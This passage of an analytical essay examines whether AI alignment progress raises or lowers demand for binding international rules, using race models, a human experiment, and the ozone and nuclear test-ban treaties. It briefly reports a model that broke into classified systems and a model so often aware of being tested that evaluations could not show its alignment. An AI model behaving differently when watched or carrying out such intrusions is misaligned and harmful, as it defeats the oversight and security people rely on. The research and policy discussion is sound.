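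Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that hardly anybody in his field believes alignment is sufficient. Most of the researchers he could think of talk about governance and competitive races all the time, and MIRI had left technical work for governance altogether. But he considers alignment necessary, and compared it to the equipment in the most secure biological laboratories. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses under much weaker precautions, but argued that the better equipment is worth developing anyway. Somebody has to invent it and make it cheap, while others persuade laboratories to use it or campaign against the most dangerous experiments.

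Casper answered that he had been writing mainly for the leading AI companies and their allies. He added that existing alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough for safety. Byrnes strongly disagreed because he expects future systems to be much harder to align. The dispute began over institutions, but it was also partly about how close alignment is to being solved.

Casper's confidence in alignment has not made him want less governance, because better alignment would not remove the dangers that worry him most. News of an alignment breakthrough should lower demand for rules mostly among people who want them because they fear misalignment.

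Another commenter thought that the institutional task would last a few decades at most. They argued that greater intelligence can overcome most of today's coordination problems, so people could solve them with aligned systems far more capable than themselves. If so, alignment might eventually replace a treaty. But it offers little protection before such systems exist, and somebody would still have to decide whose instructions the systems follow. Casper worried that people could use the commenter's view to justify harmful actions.

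The Singapore Consensus says that technical solutions alone are far from sufficient, a position close to Casper's. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The 2026 edition added a fourth research area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because efforts at prevention had shown gaps. Agreement across rival companies and countries gives this position some credibility, but Casper was one of the three lead writers, so the document is not independent support for his view. It is a research agenda and doesn't call for a binding treaty.

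### Prohibition, restraint and research

Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. In the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he called for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He argues that no technical solution is in sight and that progress in making AI more capable is far outpacing research on controlling it. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. He also argues that even if one scientist found a solution, only governments could stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

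A convincing announcement of an alignment breakthrough would weaken the first reason, and a campaign that relied on that reason would be in the position Dai warned about. The second reason would still hold, because it concerns developers who don't use the method. It would lose force only if the method were so cheap or profitable that every developer adopted it, as with Fix A.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, thinks that stopping development would damage AI safety research. She argued in 2023 that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers need to test their ideas on real models, and a pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in her view their theories achieved very little. She also thought alignment and capability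 were almost inseparable, so she expected alignment research to stall if capability research stopped.

Critics replied that the failure of the early theories doesn't show that the newer methods work. Training a model to behave politely may not change its goals. Her argument is also weaker now, because a pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4 and plenty to study in them for some time.

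Belrose's other objections have less to do with alignment. She argued that chips would keep improving during a software pause. If their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would increase 16-fold in ten years, and ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. She also thought a global pause was very unlikely, and that enforcing one could lead to permanent tyranny. Like Casper, she thought alignment research had gone well, but she drew the opposite conclusion about controls. Her position is consistent with the fear that technical optimism lowers demand for binding rules, although she says her other objections would be enough by themselves.

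Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic had troubled Dai, published a long essay on the question in 2026, writing in a personal capacity. He thinks safety research takes time, which slowing AI development can provide. He argues that if people admit humanity might need such restraint to survive but refuse to prepare for it, their plan amounts to dying in the cases where it is needed. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

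Carlsmith's main reason is that he doubts international restraint would last. Governments can watch large data centres but would find it much harder to tell whether a rival was secretly improving its algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but he still expects an agreement to give researchers only a few years and doubts it could give them decades, so they would have to use the time well.

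He therefore wants an agreement to permit further development once a system meets a safety standard. He compares this to a company's responsible scaling policy, and thinks governments would be more willing to adopt it than a ban that sets no conditions for resuming development. Such an agreement depends directly on technical research, because it could only prohibit development unless someone worked out the standard and showed that a system met it.

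Carlsmith's employer sells AI, so the view that alignment work remains worthwhile suits it. But he also favours laws that would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified a system's safety, which he says is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

### Research that demonstrates danger

Much safety research finds problems rather than removing them, though the dispute has so far mostly treated it as work that removes them. Guest and colleagues count model organisms of misalignment as alignment work, and suggest that they could also inform policy discussions. These are small systems in which researchers deliberately produce a dangerous failure so that they can study it. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argued that if attempts to stop users from tricking chatbots into giving harmful answers keep failing, the results support a more cautious policy. Dai's own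 advice, to make hidden problems visible, also requires technical work.

The best recent example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which, according to Miotti, Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. He quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that it broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Miotti says this led the Trump administration to set up its voluntary reviews of new models. Anthropic then released a scaled-back version called Fable 5. The administration used export controls to keep foreigners from using either model, which forced Anthropic to disable both.

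Miotti is a campaigner and may overstate how directly one event led to the next. Still, a government that had resisted binding AI rules intervened within months of learning what a model could do. The measures it chose were national, though, and a demonstration of danger may lead a government to keep a technology for itself rather than seek a treaty.

Warnings about AI's risks may also encourage people to build it. Guest and colleagues note that arguments about these risks often involve the claim that AI could be very powerful, and that concern about the risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They think further warnings may have little effect now that AI's potential is so widely discussed. Most governments already knew by 2026 that AI was powerful, so a new demonstration of the risks probably increases fear more than ambition.

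### Disagreements about facts and about values

Whether visible problems delay deployment seems to depend on the problem. Mythos fits Dai's argument closely, because anyone could understand the danger and the restrictions on the scaled-back version allowed that version to be released.

But companies sometimes deploy AI systems despite unresolved safety problems. The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of real people as comparatively mature, but incidents have greatly increased, partly because some companies sell systems without effective safeguards. Anthropic also released Claude 4.6 even though, the Consensus reports, the evaluation group Apollo Research found the model so often aware of being tested that the tests could not give reliable evidence of its alignment.

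A visible problem may be more likely to delay a release when the harm would fall on governments and large companies than when it would fall on scattered individuals or when nobody can say how bad it is. Three cases are too few to establish this. Companies could help settle it by publishing when each model was ready, when it was released, and the reason for any gap. If Dai is right, releases should follow soon after the problems delaying them are solved.

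Other disagreements are also factual, though harder to resolve. Data on how much safeguards cost laboratories and how much revenue they bring in would test the claim that careful laboratories fall behind. Belrose and Carlsmith disagree about how much a pause would help alignment research, and a short pause would provide some evidence. Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1–2%, and the chance that a successful global pause would end in tyranny at roughly 30–40%. Most people who accepted both figures would oppose a pause whatever their values. But both figures are personal guesses, and no experiment could test the one about tyranny.

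People who agreed on every such figure could still disagree about a pause. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of living people die each year, and assumes a 0.1% annual risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation's future. If a safe superintelligence would end both, someone who cares only about people alive today should accept another year's delay when that year's research lowers the risk from AI by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation needs a reduction of only about 0.1 points. If research lowers the risk by 0.3 points a year, only the second person should want to wait.

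In both cases the value of waiting depends on how fast research reduces the risk. By this measure, a pause is worthless if researchers learn nothing during it. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for a pause, until the remaining risk is so small that another year can't reduce it much. Carlsmith criticises some supporters of restraint for ignoring this and demanding something close to proof of safety before development resumes.

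People also disagree about how bad permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that restraint would help authoritarian states. People disagree, too, about whether researchers who could fix a visible problem may leave it unfixed to keep leaders worried. Even if Dai is right about how leaders behave, some people will refuse to do this because those harmed by the problem never agreed to the strategy.

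## How safety progress changes the incentive to race

Carlsmith doubts that international restraint would last, but he also thinks people tend to overstate the incentive to race. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. A country that builds it while its rival holds back faces a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that it leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the world order is somewhere between what each would have chosen.

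Carlsmith argues that this needn't be a prisoner's dilemma, though many people would call it one, because a country whose rival holds back may have good reason to hold back too, depending on how much it values each outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. The table adds invented values of 100 points for a world the country leads, 40 for one its rival leads, 70 for one in between and 0 for extinction. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

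| Who rushes | Risk of extinction | Value to the country | Risk after a fix | Value after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 63 | 5% | 66.5 |
| Only the country itself | 50% | 50 | 25% | 75 |
| Only its rival | 60% | 16 | 30% | 28 |
| Both | 55% | 33 | 27.5% | 51.5 |

Before the fix, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 63 points by holding back and 50 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 16 by holding back and 33 by racing. So it does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both restraint and racing are stable as long as both countries expect them. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will race may bring about the race it fears.

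He also mentions a more hopeful version, in which two rushed projects can fail separately. With the same figures, the risk when both countries rush is 80%, and rushing is worth 14 points, less than the 16 a country gets by holding back. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

The last two columns show what happens if a new alignment method halves every risk. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 66.5 points by holding back and 75 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the country gets 28 by holding back and 51.5 by rushing. Rushing scores higher in both cases, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had trusted each other would now both rush, and the risk of extinction would rise from 10% to 27.5% even though the method works as promised.

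The method's effect on the value of a binding agreement depends on what the countries were doing before. If they were already holding back, an agreement would have added nothing, and it now adds 15 points. If they were racing, an agreement would have been worth 30 points and is now worth 15. A perfect method would make the agreement worth nothing. The agreement must also do more than before. In the stag hunt, it only has to give each side good evidence that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must also impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the 8.5 points a country gains by cheating.

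### Less danger or faster progress

The halved risks in that example combine two possible effects of safety research. It might reduce the danger of building systems nobody fully understands, or it might help people understand new systems sooner. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats these separately, and they have opposite effects on the incentive to race. The two economists finished the paper in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing, meaning deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

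In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, which is below one. Disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It then occurs at random, at a rate λ, and permanently ends both firms' profits.

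Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they rise with the threshold and their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β and they live with the hazard. When λ is constant and the firms discount future profits at rate r, each firm's payoff is

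- pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing therefore pays at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits that racing brings, and the left-hand side is the danger it adds.

The figures in this example are invented. If α − β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.10. When λ is 0.12, or roughly an 11% chance of disaster a year, pacing has the higher payoff. If a technical fix halves λ to 0.06, both firms would rather race. If safety research also speeds up, raising g to 0.75, the cut-off falls to 0.05 and pacing has the higher payoff again.

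This comparison of joint payoffs shows which outcome both firms prefer, but a firm that prefers joint pacing may still race if it expects its rival to race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They find two cut-offs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, their pacing strategy is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the two, either can happen. The cases below use α = 0.30 and β = 0.10.

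| Case | λ | g | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Exceeding the threshold becomes half as dangerous | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Racing |
| Safety research speeds up | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Pacing |
| Both changes | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Racing or pacing |

A binding limit would be most useful to the firms in the first and last cases, where both prefer pacing but may end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of this kind, the leading firm would lose only about 1.5% of its payoff by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, but that is enough to keep it racing. When safety research speeds up and the hazard stays high, the firms can slow down without a binding limit.

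When the hazard halves and nothing else changes, the firms lose their own reason to want a limit and would oppose one, because they earn more by racing. The public may disagree, since it now has a stronger reason to want a limit. Under pacing there was no chance of disaster, but with the hazard at 0.06 a year, two racing firms have a 45% chance of causing one within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster destroys, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

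It is hard to say which of the two effects real safety research has. Better containment, which makes it easier to shut down a system that misbehaves, would mostly lower λ. Methods that let researchers align each new generation of models sooner would raise g. A single breakthrough might do neither. It could raise the threshold once without changing how fast it rises, in which case the firms could safely race up to the new level and would then face the same choice as before.

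In the model, firms may keep racing even when safety research speeds up. If the hazard grows in proportion to how far capability exceeds safety, racing can remain stable however close g comes to full speed. A leading firm also prefers to keep racing if capability starts far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth in which the danger continued.

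Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can use this time to build a lead before its rival responds. With the starting figures and a discount rate of 0.30, pacing holds if the delay is no longer than about 2.4 years. If a modest fix lowers the hazard from 0.12 to 0.105, both firms still prefer pacing, but it holds only if the delay is no longer than about six months. A small safety improvement can therefore leave restraint possible but make it depend much more on quick detection.

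### How much of the gain a race gives back

A race doesn't necessarily cancel all the benefit of a safety improvement. If a fix halves the danger of each risky act, total danger rises only when people take more than twice as many risks. Gan's race model, which he applied to the White House Accord, has this kind of partial risk compensation.

In the model, three laboratories compete during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, they spend half their compute on making AI more capable, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%.

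Slower development helps because safety knowledge accumulates over time. But a laboratory that waits gives its rivals a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A racing laboratory will therefore wait another month only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. If only one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls only to 57%.

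Gan then models two ways to improve safety, either forcing every laboratory to spend a larger share of its compute on safety or making safety research more productive. The last column below is calculated by subtraction from his figures.

| Case | Share of compute racing laboratories spend on capability | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule | Reduction from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
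| 5% of compute on safety | 50% | 75% | 5.8% | 69 points |
| 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% | 50 points |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% | 4.9% | 61 points |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 44% | 3.5% | 41 points |

In every case, the laboratories respond to better safety by racing harder. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if they kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. In the cases with more productive research, Gan finds that the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The improvement is still worth having because the world is safer than before.

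By the test used earlier, better safety is partly a substitute for the common rule, but a 41-point reduction in risk would still justify an agreement with a cost of 5. The actual cost, though, would probably be much higher. Without the extra safety work, the rule in Gan's model leaves less than a thousandth of each laboratory's compute for capability research, which is close to a pause. If governments would accept a delay of at most twelve months, the best common rule lowers the risk only from 75% to 47%.

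These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories in his model would race at that speed. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 points, to 3.8%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and he leaves out the laboratories' income from customers during the takeoff.

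In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), competitors divide their spending between safety and performance, a choice the laboratories in Gan's model don't make. The paper studies how the price of computing power affects this choice. A government could then influence safety through prices as well as rules.

### When safer technology makes disaster more likely

Risk compensation can also more than cancel a safety gain, so that total risk rises. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states competing to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to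 cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

In one of their examples enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. What the states do depends on the chance that deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20%, both hold back at first. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
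- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both states deploy the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

If engineers reduce that chance from 21% to 16%, each deployment becomes safer, but the states switch from holding back to deploying everything, so the overall risk of disaster rises. After that, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk, because the states can't respond by deploying more.

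Bitter rivals run a greater risk overall, but safety improvements are more likely to help them because they are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already. Between countries that get on fairly well, a safety improvement has to be larger before it does more good than harm. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results on powerful weapons until those results would reduce the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided partly for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety could lead governments to use these weapons while the danger is still considerable.

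Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, in which an act is as harmful as before but somebody else bears the harm. Making a developer liable for damage addresses moral hazard, but a developer who pays for every accident may still take more risks when accidents become rarer. This may even be reasonable if the developer estimates the danger correctly and bears all the harm.

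A related group, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), built an interactive model of the same problem, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In its starting scenario, researchers find a way to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the model suggests that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make the world's AI systems safer, and that people also need to think strategically about how they deploy and govern the research.

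The models give different answers on whether the world ends up safer, mainly because they assume different starting behaviour. In Gan's model, laboratories are already racing, so better safety can only make them race somewhat harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may be pacing because they fear a disaster, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, states may be holding back for the same reason. When a fix removes enough of that fear, their restraint can disappear all at once. Dai and his commenters had much the same disagreement, about how far company leaders actually hold back.

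### A race between human players

Calculations like these assume that players work out their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people actually do. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money.

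A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose all the money earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The main analysis covers 338 people.

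Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe development. A separate test of each participant's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. They added the 10% group after seeing how people in the first two behaved, and it differed from both by about a third of a standard deviation. Their discussion and statistical models indicate more unsafe choices when the danger was low, as risk compensation would predict, but the caption to one chart reports the opposite.

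Even if players took more risks when the danger was low, this almost certainly offset only part of the safety gain. Players in the 10% group faced at most a 10% chance of a setback, even if they always chose unsafe development. In the 60% group, a player who chose it in one round out of five faced a 12% chance, and players in every group chose it often.

Unsafe development was more clearly linked to rivals' behaviour. After an opponent chose it, a player's odds of doing so in the next round were more than twice as high. This fits Carlsmith's stag hunt, in which each side copies what it expects of the other. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández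 Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they caution against treating them as causal.

Stafford and colleagues offer a possible reason why falling behind might make people reckless. In their model, a laggard that hates its rival and still has a fair chance of winning will cut corners. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. But the experiment does not test their model or the others, because a player's setbacks harmed only that player and carelessness could not destroy a rival's winnings.

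### Treaties, publics and mistaken beliefs

None of these models includes a treaty in the ordinary sense. Gan assumes the common rule is in place and calculates its effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can deter each other only by threatening to race. The models leave out negotiating, paying for inspectors, and using a new safety method as an argument for not joining. They can therefore show when developers would gain from a limit, but not whether governments would reach agreement on one.

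These models also leave out the public. Voters who saw companies speeding up in response to better safeguards might demand stricter rules, and if companies expected that, they might speed up less. Gan counts only the laboratories' own losses from a catastrophe, leaving out the losses to everyone else, which would matter most to voters. A fall in developers' demand for restraint is therefore poor evidence that other people want less of it.

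The most serious omission from these models is probably mistaken belief, since the players know how dangerous their technology is. Suppose that in the earlier example with two firms, a new method appears to halve the hazard of 0.12 but actually leaves it unchanged. The firms stop pacing and race because they think the hazard is 0.06. Their chance of causing a disaster within ten years is 70%. With a discount rate of 0.30, each firm's expected payoff falls from 5 to about 4.5, so even the firms are worse off, which would not happen if the method worked.

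Carlsmith points out that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and may not want an agreement. In the two-country example, a government that thinks the risk is zero expects 100 points from rushing alone and 70 whether both countries rush or neither does, so it gains nothing from an agreement. Its rival may fully understand the danger, but once it expects the other to rush, it gets 33 points by rushing and only 16 by holding back, so false reassurance in one government is enough to start the race.

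## Technology that makes an agreement cheaper or easier to check

The racing models assume a common rule. A government deciding whether to accept one has to consider what it would give up and whether its rivals would comply. Technology can raise demand for an agreement by reducing what the government gives up or by making it more confident that its rivals will comply.

The earlier test assumed that other states would keep their word. Suppose instead that they do so with probability p, and that the agreement brings no benefit if they cheat. A state then gains from joining when

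p × (risk without it − risk with it) × loss > cost of joining

In the original example the agreement cut risk by 6 points and cost 5. A state that is only 70% sure of its rivals values the agreement at 4.2 points and stays out. Better verification, meaning the technical and legal means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, might raise its confidence to 90% and the value to 5.4. Alternatively, a cheaper way of complying might lower the cost to 4, and the state would join even at 70%. Cheaper compliance also leaves rivals with less to gain by cheating, so it may raise p too. (If being cheated is worse than having no agreement, the state will need to be surer still.)

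The best-documented examples of the two routes are the ozone treaty of 1987 and the long effort to ban nuclear tests. Neither concerns AI.

### The ozone treaty and the chemicals that followed it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by the end of the century.

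Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), places most of the technical progress in replacing CFCs after the Montreal Protocol. This contradicts a popular account in which DuPont, the largest producer, already had replacements and so had no reason to fight the treaty. In 1987 good replacements existed only for some uses. Makers of spray cans could use gases such as butane, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, chemists had a promising compound, HFC-134a, but nobody sold it commercially and the toxicity tests would take years. Electronics firms thought they had nothing as good as the CFC they used to clean circuit boards.

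DuPont's statements changed with the threat of regulation and with the science.

| Date | What DuPont said or did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone | Americans were debating a ban on CFC sprays |
| About 1980 | Wound down its search for replacements | Further American rules looked unlikely |
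| 1986 | Said replacements could be ready in about five years if the market justified them, and backed a global limit | Governments were preparing to negotiate a treaty |
| Early March 1988 | Told three senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts | Governments had signed the treaty, but it was not yet in force |
| Late March 1988 | Announced that it would stop making CFCs | A scientific panel had just reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere |

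The 1986 forecast depended on a rule restricting CFCs, because the new chemicals would cost several times as much and few customers would pay the difference while CFCs remained legal. In that respect, the new chemicals were like Fix B. DuPont had earlier put its research aside when there was no such rule.

Once the treaty was signed, the search for CFC replacements sped up. Producers from several countries pooled their toxicity testing. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent derived partly from citrus fruit could clean many of its circuit boards, and other firms found ways to avoid cleaning them at all. Parson gives much of the credit to the expert panels that advised governments under the treaty. Many members were industry engineers whose firms had to give up CFCs anyway, so they had reason to find out what worked. Their reports showed negotiators that deeper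 cuts were practical. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

So industry could tolerate a 50% cut because it expected replacements, and the cut then led companies to develop the replacements that made a ban possible. DuPont also had a commercial motive, because once it expected American limits, it wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The newer chemicals also looked more profitable than CFCs.

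Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), doubts that cheap compliance was the main reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. He cites an American government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,352 billion after costs. The cost estimate depended on assumptions about new chemicals, but on these figures the protocol would have benefited the country even if compliance had cost dozens of times more. Barrett gives more weight to the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining attractive to governments with less to gain.

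An AI treaty could use the same sequence for safeguards. A modest requirement would create a market for cheaper audits or better containment, and governments could tighten the rule as these became available. The comparison works less well for limits on development. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but a company told to stop training larger models has no equally valuable product to sell instead. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas frontier models make up most of the business at OpenAI and Anthropic.

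### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Nuclear test bans depended much more on checking. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four countries on each side of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess whether a ban could be policed. The Conference of Experts proposed about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships. It concluded that this network could distinguish most earthquakes from underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Under the proposal, inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the network could not identify.

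The scientists' agreement broke down that winter, as more research made a ban look harder to police, at least at first. Data from new American tests in Nevada suggested that the threshold was closer to 20 kilotons, and Soviet delegates resisted reopening the question. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would produce a signal hundreds of times weaker. A later experiment found a smaller but still large reduction of about 70 times.

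Inspection of the doubtful sites became the central dispute. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban came down to the number of inspections a year. The United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviets regarded inspectors as spies, while many American senators thought even seven visits too few.

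A calculation with invented figures shows why seismology mattered more than the haggling over the number of inspections. Suppose 100 tremors a year remain unexplained, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. They would have a 31% chance of reaching at least one test site with seven visits and a 14% chance with three. If better instruments explained all but 20 of the tremors, with the five tests still among those 20, the chances would rise to 92% and 60%. Three visits with better instruments would therefore be more likely to reach a test site than seven visits without them.

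In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, so its scope matched what the parties could check. That scope also suited the parties because the public feared fallout, which underground tests largely avoided, and the American and Soviet militaries wanted to keep testing. About three quarters of all nuclear explosions have taken place underground.

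The instruments kept improving, partly because the United States had begun funding seismology on a large scale after Geneva. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The results helped settle a dispute over how to estimate the size of an explosion, and two treaties signed in the 1970s, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, finally came into force in 1990.

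The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. Its monitoring system has 337 planned facilities, most of them now working. They record seismic waves and sound in the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Until they do, nobody can demand an on-site inspection.

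### When better detection is not enough

Seismologists made a nuclear test ban enforceable, but some governments did not want one. In 1982 the Reagan administration declined to resume talks on a complete ban, citing problems with verification. Later in the decade, as monitoring improved, officials said the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Verification had been one of several objections, and the easiest to defend in public.

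When the US Senate rejected the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. The government was already spending heavily on supercomputers and laboratory experiments to maintain the warheads without explosions. This programme made testing easier to give up, much as new chemicals had made CFCs easier to give up, but many senators did not yet trust it. Party politics also played a part in the vote.

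A government can always ask for more certainty, because no monitoring network can prove that nobody has run a test. Asking opponents of an agreement in advance what level of detection would satisfy them can show how much verification matters to them. If they name a level and later refuse an agreement that meets it, they probably had other reasons. Research on detection is unlikely to change their minds if they cannot name a level.

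### Locks for a rival's weapons

Rivals have sometimes shared technology that makes weapons safer, without agreeing to reduce their arsenals. Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States passed the basic idea to the Soviet Union, because a Soviet accident or rogue officer could also have killed Americans. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

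The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), uses this case and later ones to explain why nuclear powers sometimes refuse such help. Their reasons include secrecy and the fear that a state with safer weapons will adopt a more dangerous posture. Pakistan, for example, was thought to keep its warheads disassembled, and reliable locks might have persuaded it to keep them assembled and ready to use. This would be risk compensation by a state. Officials' worry about it is easier to document than any case in which a lock led a country to deploy more weapons.

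Ding argues that the United States did not share its advanced permissive action links (PALs) with China because the technology had become harder to explain. A government can describe a simple lock in a speech or a short paper. By the 1990s, though, PALs were part of a warhead's internal design, so explaining them well would have required long contact between weapons scientists who trusted one another. American and Russian laboratories developed that contact after the Cold War, but American and Chinese laboratories had less time to do so.

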